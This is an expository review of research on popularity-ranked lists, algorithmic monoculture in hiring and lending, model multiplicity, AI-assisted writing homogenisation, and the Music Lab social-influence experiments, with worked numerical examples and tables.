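### Lists sorted by popularity

When a site sorts a list by popularity, a single click can put one option above another. *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* (Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic, 2019) analyses this case. In its model, a user notices a link with a probability that depends on the link's position, then clicks if it is relevant. Relevance depends only on the link, and popularity affects clicks only through the order.

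This can lock in a worse link. Suppose users notice the top link 80% of the time and the second link 40% of the time. Link A is relevant to 30% of users and link B to 50%.

| Order | Users who click A | Users who click B | Link that gains more clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on top | 24% | 20% | A |
| B on top | 12% | 40% | B |

Whichever link is on top gets more new clicks and tends to stay there. A's share of new clicks jumps from 23% to 55% when it takes the lead, which puts its influence curve inside the lock-in region. If A were relevant to only 18% of users, it would get clicks from 14% of users even when on top, fewer than B's 20%, and would lose its place. A worse link can stay on top only if the advantage of position outweighs the difference in relevance.

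Analytis and colleagues prove that the order of such a list eventually stops changing. An order can be final only if each link receives more clicks than the one below it, and every order that meets this condition has some chance of becoming final. A long list can have many such orders, especially if attention drops quickly from one position to the next. The result still applies if a site's ranking score includes other features, as long as popularity counts towards the score.

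Real lists may not follow the theory this closely. If a site re-sorts its list once a day, a one-click lead changes nothing until the next update. Personalised lists put different options on top for different users, which probably makes the jump smaller. Some sites try to correct click counts for position, so that a link gets no credit merely for being on top. Analytis and colleagues caution that this may not remove the advantage if users treat a high rank as a sign of quality.

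Giving popularity more weight does not always make the outcome worse. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues, 2022) models users who look at only K items and always pick the best of them. The chance of looking at an item is proportional to its popularity rank raised to the power −α, so a larger α directs more attention to the most popular items.

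If α is 0, users look at random items. Looking at two each is enough for the popularity ranking to match the quality ranking in the long run, although many users never see a good item. If α is between 0 and 1, users may have to look at a very large number of items to guarantee that match. If α is above 1, looking at a few items is enough again, but the best item increasingly monopolises the market.

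A likely reason is that under a mild bias, users spread their attention over a long list. A mediocre item near the top gets extra views, but users seldom see it alongside the best one. Under a strong bias, nearly everyone looks at the same few items, so once a better item reaches second place, users see it alongside the leader on almost every visit.

The benefit of a strong bias depends on users comparing the items they see. Gaeta and colleagues add users who simply take the most popular item. As the share of these users grows, it becomes harder for popularity to match quality, and beyond some point the other users cannot restore the match, however many items they inspect.

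### Why fewer items can attract more clicks

Sorting by popularity can also favour a whole class of items because there are few of them. Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019), in *The Few-get-richer*, give the example of a search page with 20 news sources, each left-leaning or right-leaning. If only three are left-leaning, readers who want a left-leaning source concentrate their clicks on those three, which rise to the top and also collect clicks from readers who don't mind which side they read. If 17 are left-leaning, the same readers spread their clicks too thinly to lift any of them. Three left-leaning sources can therefore attract more clicks in total than 17 would.

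In the model, a user's chance of clicking an item is proportional to the user's preference for the item's class, divided by the number of items in the class, and multiplied by β for each place higher in the list. β is greater than 1, so an item is more likely to be clicked when it is higher in the list. Users arrive one at a time, and the list re-sorts after every click.

Germano and colleagues prove that, after enough users, a class of items gets more clicks if it has fewer than M/(1 + β) items than if it has more than βM/(1 + β), where M is the total number of items, not the marginal majority effect. With 20 items in total and β = 1.22, a class gets more clicks with nine items or fewer than with 11 or more.

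The proof requires that only a small share of users have a strong preference for either class, so the result depends heavily on how the model treats everyone else. The model assumes that indifferent users give the two classes equal weight, however many items each contains. With three items in one class and 17 in the other, an item in the small class starts with almost six times the weight of an item in the large one. If indifferent users instead gave each item equal weight, only users with strong preferences would give items in the small class an advantage.

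Germano and colleagues tested the prediction on 786 people recruited online, using pictures of cats and dogs. Each participant saw a vertical list of 20 buttons, clicked one, and rated the picture it revealed. Because the pictures were hidden until then, their quality could not affect which button people chose. Dog pictures started at the bottom of the list. Participants were split into eight groups of about 100. In four groups the order stayed fixed, and in the other four the list was re-sorted by clicks.

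| Dog pictures in the list of 20 | Dog pictures' share of clicks, fixed order | Dog pictures' share of clicks, sorted by popularity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 71% |
| 8 | 40% | 76% |
| 12 | 37% | 69% |
| 17 | 44% | 53% |

Three dog pictures attracted fewer clicks than 17 when the order was fixed, but more when popularity determined the order. The prediction that fewer pictures always attract more clicks did not hold exactly, because eight attracted more than three. Germano and colleagues attribute this to chance differences between the groups: 64 of the 99 people who saw eight dog pictures called themselves dog people, compared with 56 of the 101 who saw three. When they used the model fitted to their data to simulate groups with the same mix of people, the dog pictures' share rose steadily from 47% with 17 pictures to 75% with three.

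The fitted value of β was 1.22, so moving an item from the bottom of the list to the top made it about 44 times as likely to attract a click, relative to the others. Position mattered this much partly because participants could see only three or four buttons without scrolling.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that sorting by popularity helps items climb from the bottom than that a smaller group of items gets more clicks. Dog pictures gained from sorting in all four comparisons. The comparison between three pictures and 17 depends on one run of each list, and a few early clicks could have changed either result. Several independent runs of each list would have shown how much the outcome varies.

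If the few-get-richer effect is real, items from a minority class can reach the top in nearly every rerun, even though chance decides which of them ranks highest. Germano and colleagues warn that banning some outlets that publish fake news could therefore increase total traffic to such outlets, because readers who want them would concentrate on the few that remain. They suggest that ranking algorithms that use clicks should also account for the number of items in each class.

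## Theory: what happens when everyone takes the same advice

People who consult the same source can all make the same mistake without seeing one another's choices. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of the qualified people who apply. If they judge applicants independently, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same screening model, the chance is 20%.

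In both cases, a qualified applicant gets two wrong rejections out of ten on average. When employers decide independently, they wrongly reject different people, so nearly everyone receives some offers. When they share a model, all ten reject the same one in five qualified applicants and accept the rest.

Independent errors also cancel when a group pools its judgments, as with the farmers' 101 signals, because the majority is wrong only if more than half of the signals are wrong. If everyone repeats the answer of one AI model, the majority is only as accurate as that model.

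### Two firms and one ranking

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or model. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field grows the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock, and even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the judgment it replaces.

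In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate would be worth the same to either firm, but neither firm knows how much. A firm can use its own recruiter's ranking of the candidates or buy an algorithm's ranking. The two recruiters are equally accurate and make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate, but it would give both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate still available in its ranking.

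In this example with invented numbers, Eve and Frank are equally strong candidates, and Gus is a weak one. The rankings differ in where they put Gus.

| | Gus first | Gus second | Gus last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter's ranking | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| The algorithm's ranking | 5% | 50% | 45% |

If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires first gets a strong candidate 95% of the time. The other firm takes the second name on the same list, which is Gus half the time. Each firm is equally likely to go first, so each has a 72.5% chance of a strong hire.

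Now suppose one of them switches back to its recruiter. If it hires first, it gets a strong candidate 80% of the time. If it hires second, there is a 5% chance that the other firm has already hired Gus, and otherwise a 60% chance that its recruiter ranks the remaining strong candidate above him, so it gets a strong candidate 62% of the time. The average is 71%, so the firm keeps the algorithm. The table shows a firm's chance of a strong hire for every combination.

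| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 74% | 71% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 85.5% | 72.5% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both firms use it and each has a 72.5% chance of a strong hire. Without it, each would have a 74% chance. Their chances are lower with the algorithm because they share its errors. If another vendor sold an equally accurate ranking with independent errors, the firm hiring second could use that one and get a strong candidate about 72% of the time instead of 50%.

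Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under two conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is on average better than its second. A committee filling two jobs would then do better to hire its top candidate and rank the others again the next day than to hire the second name on its original list. The second condition is that a firm that hires after another does better if the earlier firm used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then for any level of recruiter accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt, even though together they would do better using their own recruiters.

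Whether the conditions hold depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. They always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, sharing makes no difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan find that with 15 candidates and errors that are occasionally very large, the firm hiring second can even do better with its competitor's list than with an equally accurate list of its own.

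The losses in their examples are small. With three candidates and bell-curve errors, total hiring quality falls by about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The losses also depend on the algorithm being only moderately better than the recruiters. If it is much better, both firms gain by sharing it.

### How large the loss can be

Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how bad monoculture could get in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) answers this for any number of firms and rankings. It compares the total value of the people hired when each firm picks the source of advice that is best for itself with the highest total that any allocation of those sources could achieve. Selfish choices always produce at least half of the highest total. In the example with Gus, the best allocation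 is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other to use its recruiter, and selfish choices produce 93% of that total.

The guarantee requires that no hire has negative value and that, for any two candidates, a ranking is at least as likely to put them in the right order as in the wrong one. Biased rankings can break the second requirement. If the right order may be as little as 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the best total can be up to

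1 + 1/(1 − δ)²

times what the firms achieve. At δ = 0.5, that is five times. With no limit on the bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

Even without bias, firms can lose almost half the value they could have hired. Imagine 100 firms hiring in random order from an enormous pool that contains only two valuable candidates, one worth slightly less than the other. One list always ranks the best candidate first and everyone else in random order. A second list puts both valuable candidates somewhere in the top 100. Every firm chooses the first list for the 1% chance of hiring first and getting the best candidate, and almost certainly nobody finds the other valuable candidate. If they had all used the second list, they would have hired both. Every firm has access to both lists, so the loss in this example comes from choosing the wrong list to share.

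### Equally accurate models that disagree

Chance can also determine which model everyone shares. Developers can often train many models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, which Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) call model multiplicity. Suppose ten of 1,000 job applicants are qualified. One model selects all ten except Juan, and another selects all ten except Alice. Each makes one mistake in 1,000, so employers can't choose between them on accuracy. If every employer buys the model that misses Juan, he gets no interviews anywhere.

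*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a proof that multiplicity is inevitable when data are finite. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) shows that if each model is wrong about 5% of people, just over 20 models can give conflicting predictions about every person, because each model may be wrong about a different 5%. This can happen even if all the models treat groups equally by a standard statistical measure. According to *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), developers in medicine commonly deploy one model without considering equally valid ones that would judge some patients differently.

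*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025) points out that multiplicity and monoculture seem to contradict each other, because a strict monoculture has only one model. They are compatible if developers could have trained many models but everybody uses the same one. Juan would then lose in every rerun with that model, but he might succeed if the developer retrained it.

### When an arbitrary rejection is wrong

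Suppose a lender's data include a few graduates of one small college, all of whom happened to default. A model trained on those data may reject every later applicant from the college, even though the pattern was a coincidence and the lender loses good customers. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, argued in 2022 that such a rule is arbitrary because it does not serve the lender's own aims, but that a single lender who uses it does not wrong the applicants. Lenders must keep their promises and must not discriminate by race or sex, but they have no duty to anyone to pursue their own profits efficiently.

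The case changes if most lenders use the same rule, because a rejected applicant cannot then go elsewhere. Creel and Hellman hold that shutting someone out of credit or work altogether requires a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. Lenders can justify an accurate rule because it saves them money, but Creel and Hellman think even this may not be enough if the exclusion is severe. On their view, the harm depends on how widely lenders use the rule and how important the opportunity is.

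Creel and Hellman therefore try to reduce uniformity rather than remove the arbitrary rules, which are hard to find. They suggest that developers keep several models of about equal accuracy and pick one at random for each decision, so that Juan and Alice would each get some interviews. Competition among vendors may not provide enough variety, because rivals often train on the same few available datasets.

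### Measuring shared failure

To measure how far different systems fail the same people, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share to expect if the systems failed independently:

H = P(all k systems fail the same person) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here f₁ is the failure rate of the first system, and so on. H is 1 if failures coincide only as often as they would by chance. If two lenders each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, both would reject 4% of them by chance. If both actually reject 10%, H is 2.5. If the lenders share one model, both reject the same 20% and H is 5.

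A value above 1 does not prove that the systems share anything, because some people are hard for any system to judge. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that accounting for this difficulty can remove most of the apparent excess agreement between AI models.

Bommasani and colleagues therefore directly varied whether models shared training data. Using US census records, they trained three models to predict whether people had a job, how much they earned and whether they had health insurance. H was generally higher when all three models were trained on the same people's records than when each was trained on a separate sample, though not consistently at every sample size. Accuracy was nearly the same. H was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1, so a check of group averages would have missed much of the overlap.

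Sharing a pretrained model had a less predictable effect. The researchers trained models to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Models trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than models built on CLIP, a general-purpose image model. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that CLIP's much broader training data kept the models built on it from learning the quirks of the celebrity photographs.

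### When a shared judgment helps

The calculation with ten employers assumes that one employer's decision has no effect on another's. But employers with jobs to fill lower their standards until they fill them. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models this with many applicants and fewer jobs. All firms want the same qualities but see only a noisy score for each applicant. Each firm makes offers to everyone who scores above its cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. The cutoffs adjust until every job is taken.

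The number of people left without a job is therefore the same whether the firms share one score or each produce their own, but who those people are differs. With independent scores, an applicant needs only one score above the cutoff. Any single score may be badly wrong, but as the number of firms grows, a strong applicant's highest score almost always exceeds a weaker applicant's highest score. Firms then hire almost exactly the most able people, even though each firm judges poorly and none shares information. This holds only if extreme errors are rare enough. With a shared score, a strong applicant who is scored too low by mistake has the same low score at every firm, so adding firms does not help.

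Applicants as a group do better with the shared score. Someone whose score clears the cutoff gets an offer from every firm, so everyone who finds a job gets their first choice. With independent scores, many people end up with a job lower on their list. For some strong applicants, the shared score raises the chance of getting their favourite job but lowers the chance of getting any job.

A shared score also removes the advantage of applying widely, because each extra application produces the same result. That matters in US college admissions, where applications cost money. Peng and Garg cite 2021–22 figures from the Common App, a shared application system, showing that applicants who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

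These results depend on firms wanting the same people. Peng and Garg expect a shared score to do more harm if firms' needs differ, because it would give less weight to how well a candidate fits a particular firm. Their model also leaves out prejudice against a group, which a shared score could spread to every firm.

Shared advice is easier to defend where people do not compete. If ten thousand café owners ask a model how long milk keeps, one owner's use of the answer does not hurt the others. Each owner then does best on average by using the most accurate source, although a wrong answer would reach them all at once.

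### Getting different models from the same data

Choosing at random among equally accurate models works only if those models disagree about the person being assessed. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) doubt that they always will, because structural biases can lead every equally accurate model to rate the same qualified people as risky. Organisations also tend to give a fixed number of places to the people with the lowest predicted risk, without any random selection.

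Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a developer with a single dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. Training each model on its own independent dataset would solve the problem. If one model misjudges someone with probability q, then k such models all misjudge that person with probability qᵏ. With q = 0.2, the chance that three models all misjudge the person is 0.8%, but the developer needs three times as much data.

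Training several models on the same data can help if their mistakes come from randomness in training, but it cannot supply information missing from the data. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group of qualified people whom a model can recognise only if it has seen an example. A dataset of 1,000 people contains nobody from the group 37% of the time, and every model trained on it may then reject the whole group. With 5,000 people, this happens 0.7% of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the only way to make joint failure rarer is to collect more data. The amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the joint failure rate that the developer will accept.

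Cohen and colleagues also identify a type of training method for which repeated runs do work. A method is replicable if it almost always produces the same model from different samples when its random settings stay the same. A mistake about a particular person then depends mainly on those settings rather than on the sample. Each run with new settings gives that person a nearly independent chance of a correct result, so the probability that every run fails them falls exponentially with the number of runs. However, replicability is a stronger property than the problem requires, and they recommend this approach only to developers who want replicability for other reasons. Dividing the data between two models can be enough if the aim is only to lower the average rate of joint failure.

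### Shared and personal writing assistants

A shared model can also make people's writing more alike. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, describe a writer's style by how often each feature appears in it. With repeated use of an AI assistant, the writer's style settles at

(1 − λ) × the writer's preferred style + λ × the assistant's style

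where λ measures how far the writer conforms. Suppose Ines prefers to open 90% of her letters with "Dear", Leo prefers 10%, the assistant starts at 70%, and λ is 0.5 for both. The table shows how often each of them ends up writing "Dear" under the model's rules.

| Assistant | Ines | Leo | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| Shared and never updated | 80% | 40% | 40 |
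| Shared and retrained on both users' letters | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| Personal, retrained half on the user's letters and half on the average | 77% | 23% | 53 |
| Personal, retrained only on the user's letters | 90% | 10% | 80 |

An assistant that never changes pulls everyone towards its 70% indefinitely, even if that number was an accident. Retraining on users' letters moves the assistant to 50%, the average of what the two users prefer, so the original 70% no longer matters. This happens only because Ines and Leo both give some weight to their own preferences. Retraining leaves the gap between them at 40 points, and only personalisation widens it again.

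Thejaswi and colleagues also consider writers who choose how far to conform. Standard phrasing makes a writer's text clearer and more fluent, but the writer ignores the value that other people get from variety. Writers therefore conform more than is best for the group, much as Banerjee's diners copy one another more than is best for the people who choose after them. The resulting loss has no upper limit if people care much more about differing from one another than about keeping to their own preferred style. These results come from mathematics and simulated writers. They concern only style, so people could write alike and still disagree about what they discuss.

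## Artificial markets: the Music Lab experiments and their successors

In theory, an early accident can decide what everyone chooses, but only experiments can show how often this happens with real people. Salganik and colleagues ran their parallel-worlds experiments in 2004 and 2005 on a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people listened to unknown songs and downloaded the ones they liked.

### Eight runs of the same market

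The site offered 48 songs, the most that would fit legibly on one screen. Salganik and colleagues drew the bands at random from about 1,000 paying members of a music-hosting site and dropped those that had toured widely or attracted many visitors. They showed the final list to a student-radio DJ and a music editor, who recognised none of the bands or songs.

Most participants came from Bolt, a website popular with American teenagers and young adults. Participants saw a menu of band names and song titles. They clicked a title to play the song, rated it from one to five stars, and could then download it for free. They could try as many songs as they liked, but the median participant tried one and downloaded none.

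The site randomly assigned each participant to one of nine worlds. In the independent world, about 1,400 people chose songs without seeing what others had chosen. In each of the eight influence worlds, about 700 people saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads, and participants did not know that the other worlds existed.

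Salganik and colleagues ran this design twice. In the first experiment, with 7,149 people, the songs appeared in a grid, shuffled for each person. In the second, with 7,192 people, the songs appeared in a single column, sorted by downloads in the influence worlds and shuffled in the independent world.

The table gives the results as listed in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012). The last column multiplies U by half the number of songs, which gives the share of downloads that would have to go to different songs for one world to match another.

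| | Gini coefficient | U | Downloads that would have to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, independent | 0.25 | 0.005 | 12% |
| Experiment 1, influence | 0.35 | 0.008 | 19% |
| Experiment 2, independent | 0.20 | 0.004 | 10% |
| Experiment 2, influence | 0.51 | 0.0127 | 30% |

In both experiments, all eight influence worlds were more unequal than the independent world. They also differed from one another more than chance would produce. Both the inequality and the differences between worlds were larger when the site sorted the songs by downloads.

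In the first experiment, downloads of the same song could differ widely between worlds. *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets* (Salganik, 2008) lists 10, 14, 15, 18, 25, 28, 37 and 40 downloads of "This Upcoming Winter" by the band Ember Sky in the eight influence worlds. The independent world had twice as many people as each influence world and 44 downloads, equivalent to about 22 in a world of the usual size. If people had ignored one another, chance would have kept nearly all eight counts between about 13 and 31, but three fell outside that range.

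Duncan Watts, one of the three experimenters, wrote in The New York Times that one song came first in one influence world and 40th in another. A song among the five most appealing had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five. Still, Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs varied most in market share, and middling songs varied most in rank.

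People within a single influence world seemed to agree about music, so its hits would have looked obvious to anyone who saw only that world. Salganik and colleagues suspect that experts fail to predict successes because popularity under social influence depends on more than the tastes people already had, even though the experts may judge songs and audiences well.

Some participants may have heard about particular songs from people in other worlds. Salganik and colleagues discarded the data of anyone who reported this, along with anything participants did more than two hours after registering. Any such contact they missed would have made the worlds more alike, so the true differences are probably a little larger than the measured ones.

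### Turning the chart upside down

Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, repeated the sorted-list experiment with 2,930 people who were mostly older than the Bolt users. These participants tried about twice as many songs each and downloaded 17% of the songs they tried, compared with 40% in the earlier experiment. Social influence had similar effects, but the experiment had only two influence worlds, so its estimate of unpredictability comes from a single comparison.

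*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) describes an experiment with 12,207 participants that tested whether a false lead would last. Salganik and Watts took an earlier group's download counts and inverted the ranking. The top song, with 128 downloads, swapped counts with the bottom song, which had 9. The second song swapped with the second from last, and so on. Then 9,996 new people joined. Some entered a world with the true counts, some entered one of two inverted worlds, and the rest chose independently.

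For most songs, the false popularity became real. The song that had been first before the inversion eventually recovered, but the one that had been second did not. In the world with true counts, the final ranking closely matched the songs' appeal, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (1 would mean identical rankings). In the inverted worlds, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.45.

People also downloaded less music in the inverted worlds, as figures from Salganik show.

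| | True counts | Inverted, first world | Inverted, second world | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,015 | 2,014 | 1,970 | 3,997 |
| Songs tried per person | 7.2 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 7.5 |
| Share of tried songs that people downloaded | 20% | 18% | 17% | 17% |
| Total downloads | 2,898 | 2,197 | 2,160 | 5,089 |

Total downloads were about a quarter lower in the inverted worlds. People there tried fewer songs and downloaded a smaller share of the ones they tried, and the two drops contributed about equally. The list probably led them to worse songs, and they gave up sooner. The average person downloaded 1.4 songs when shown true counts, 1.3 in the independent world, where people saw no counts, and 1.1 when shown false counts.

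Inverting the whole chart distorts the rankings much more than chance would, so the experiment cannot show how often a bad song takes the lead by itself. It does show that a large false lead can survive about 2,000 later choosers, though that may be too few to tell whether better songs would eventually recover. Van de Rijt later reanalysed Music Lab data to ask whether the better songs were still gaining ground when recruitment stopped.

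### Counts and positions

Songs demoted in the inverted worlds had two disadvantages, because the site showed a low download count beside them and also moved them down the list. The second 2006 experiment also sorted songs by download count, so its results cannot show whether the counts or the positions influenced people's choices.

The first 2006 experiment avoids this problem because its grid was in random order. Showing counts raised the Gini coefficient by 0.10 and U by 0.003. In the second experiment, counts and sorting together raised them by 0.31 and 0.0087. These figures suggest that counts alone account for about a third of the combined effect, but this is only a rough guide because the layout also changed from a grid to a column and the share of women among the participants rose from 36% to 74%.

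Krumme and colleagues used the Music Lab data to build a model that treats trying a song and downloading it as separate decisions. The chance that the next listen goes to song i is

vᵢ(αAᵢ + Dᵢ) / Σⱼ vⱼ(αAⱼ + Dⱼ)

Here v is the visibility of the song's current position, A is the share of clicks its title attracts on its own merits, and D is its number of downloads so far. After listening, the person downloads the song with probability q, which does not depend on D. A song's appeal depends on both A and q, since people can download only songs they have tried.

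The number α sets how long a song's title matters more than its download count. Krumme and colleagues chose α to fit the results, which gave 900 for the first experiment and 200 for the second. Suppose a title attracts 2% of clicks. Before anyone has downloaded the song, its weight αA is 18 in the first experiment and 4 in the second. Ten early downloads raise the weight to 28 in the first experiment, about 1.6 times its starting value, and to 14 in the second, 3.5 times its starting value. A few lucky downloads therefore change a song's prospects far more in the second experiment.

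| | Real Gini | Simulated Gini | Real U | Simulated U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.008 | 0.0072 |
| Experiment 2 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.0127 | 0.012 |

The match is good, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Krumme and colleagues tuned α to these same outcomes. When they extended the simulation of the second experiment from about 2,500 listens to 100,000, U fell by about a third, to 0.0083, and the Gini coefficient rose to 0.69. Without social influence, U fell almost to zero. In the model, a larger audience removes the differences caused by chance sampling but leaves most of those caused by social influence.

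Krumme and colleagues conclude that social influence in Music Lab affected only which songs people tried. If so, each listener formed an independent opinion of every song they heard, unlike the diners in Banerjee's cascade. The counts determined which songs they judged, and if nobody tried a good song, nobody could learn that it was good. The evidence for this conclusion is incomplete. It rests on the finding that, in the independent world, how well a title attracted clicks was unrelated to the song's download rate. Nobody in that world saw any counts, so the finding can't show whether counts would have changed people's opinions.

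Even when songs were listed in random order, their position in the column affected how often people clicked on them. People clicked most on the songs at the top, but they also clicked more than expected on the last one. In the inversion experiment, this may have helped the formerly top song, which started in last place, and may partly explain why it fared differently from the formerly second song, which started one place above it.

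Tad Hogg and Kristina Lerman ran later experiments to separate the effect of an item's position from the effect of information about others' choices. They estimated that position affects popularity about twice as much, according to *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2017), a paper Hogg and Lerman co-wrote. An item's content mattered about as much as its position. They also found that ordering alone, with no visible counts, can produce as much inequality and unpredictability as Music Lab did. In another experiment, putting the most recently recommended items first made outcomes more equal and more predictable.

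### Ranking by quality instead of popularity

If the order of a list strongly affects what people choose, a site might reduce arbitrary outcomes by choosing a better order. Abeliuk and colleagues tested this with 1,621 people recruited through Google advertisements, divided into 16 separate worlds of about 100 people each. Each person saw a list of ten science stories, picked one to read, and could then recommend it.

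Four worlds sorted the stories by number of recommendations and showed a popularity bar for each story. Eight worlds sorted them by estimated quality, meaning the share of a story's readers who recommended it, and four of these also showed the bars. The last four worlds showed the stories in random order without bars.

Ranked by this share instead of by totals, a story no longer gains just because more people have seen it.

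| Order of the stories | Popularity bars | Top story's average share of recommendations | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| By popularity | Shown | 50% | 0.57 |
| By quality | Shown | 35% | 0.52 |
| By quality | Hidden | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random | Hidden | 19% | 0.35 |

When the site sorted by popularity, a different story won in each of the four worlds, and two of the winners were of low quality. In two of the worlds, the winner was the first story anyone recommended. When the site sorted by quality and showed the bars, two high-quality stories shared the four wins. The bars still produced clear hits, but unpredictability (U) was significantly lower than under sorting by popularity.

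The winner can vary between worlds even without social influence. Four different stories also won the four random-order worlds, where nobody saw what others had done. With about 40 recommendations per world and ten stories of fairly similar quality, chance was enough to change the winner. Wins were larger under popularity sorting, where the winner took half of the recommendations, compared with about a fifth in the random-order worlds.

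The remedy worked partly because Abeliuk and colleagues estimated each story's quality from the readers in all 16 worlds combined. Every world that sorted by quality therefore showed the same order at any given moment, which alone makes the worlds more alike. Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge that a real website has only one history from which to estimate quality. Even in their experiment, early luck had some effect. In one of the worlds that sorted by quality, the story that began on top stayed there for the first quarter of the run.

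The number of worlds was also small. Unpredictability (U) was not significantly higher in the quality-sorted worlds with bars than in those without, but Abeliuk and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference of the size they saw would take 16 to 50 worlds for each ranking method. Their tests also treat the six pairs formed from four worlds as independent results, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

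Sorting by quality also assumes that counts and position do not change what readers think of a story once they have read it. If they did, a high rank would raise a story's recommendation rate, and the feedback would return. Abeliuk and colleagues looked for such an effect and found none, but each story had only about 40 readers under each ranking method, so they could have missed a modest one.

*Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2018) tested a more elaborate ranking in simulations based on Krumme and colleagues' model, with 50 songs and 400 runs. At each step, the ranking chooses the order that should produce the most downloads from the next listener, based on each song's title, estimated quality and downloads so far, and on the visibility of each position. When titles and quality were unrelated, the best song reliably became the biggest hit and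 U stayed close to zero. Sorting by downloads produced large differences between runs, and sometimes the best song got very few downloads.

The ranking did less well when the best songs had the least attractive titles. The winner then varied among several good songs and was not reliably the best one, but the ranking still produced more downloads than sorting by popularity. Abeliuk and colleagues proved that, with this ranking, showing download counts never reduces the expected number of downloads if the site knows the songs' true quality. These results suggest that social influence helps a market when the ranking steers people towards good items.

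*Aligning Popularity and Quality in Online Cultural Markets* (Van Hentenryck and colleagues, 2016) proved that in such a model, sorting by quality eventually gives the best product a monopoly. The same product wins every rerun, so the outcome is no longer arbitrary, but it is still unequal. Quality here is an average over all listeners, so a song that a fifth of them love and the rest dislike would lose to one that most find pleasant.

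### Repeating the design with other people and items

Researchers have rerun the Music Lab design with other kinds of items and, in 2026, with language-model agents instead of people. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) used AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals, such as a cross between a hammerhead shark and a macaw, instead of songs. Over two months in 2020, 549 visitors cast 2,370 votes for their favourites in 16 separate worlds. Eight worlds showed each animal's votes and made popular animals larger. The other eight hid the votes and showed all the pictures at the same size. In each group, four worlds arranged the pictures in a list and four in a "cloud" that let people see many at once.

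The main Music Lab results held up. Social influence raised inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, by about 0.08 from a base of 0.62, and raised unpredictability (U) from about 0.016 to 0.026. The cloud layout also increased inequality but did not affect unpredictability.

Visitors had also recorded whether the animals had eyes, legs, scales and other features, so Epstein and colleagues could see what kind of animal each world preferred. Visitors in most worlds favoured animals with a head, eyes and a nose, but those in several influence worlds settled on underwater creatures without these features. The animals that received votes were also more varied within influence worlds than within independent ones. Epstein and colleagues therefore think that unpredictability can be good for culture, because each community explores a different set of possibilities. A person who visits only one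 world sees little of this benefit, because they can't compare it with the others.

This replication is weaker than the original. Each world had about 34 voters, compared with 700 in Music Lab. Epstein and colleagues had planned for 1,000 participants but stopped early because too few people came, and they replaced the measure of unpredictability they had announced in advance. Worlds diverged significantly in the kind of animal they preferred on only one of three measures across all worlds, but on all three in the worlds that used lists. Some of the effect also came from picture size rather than the information in the counts, because a larger picture attracts attention whatever its size means. Epstein and colleagues sorted the lists by votes even in the independent worlds, so position favoured popular animals there too, and the extra inequality in the influence lists must come from the counts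 and the picture sizes.

Epstein and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli found no evidence that social influence changed which songs people chose. Participants sat in a supervised computer laboratory and chose among ten songs. Epstein and colleagues think the participants did not need others' opinions because they had time to listen to every song.

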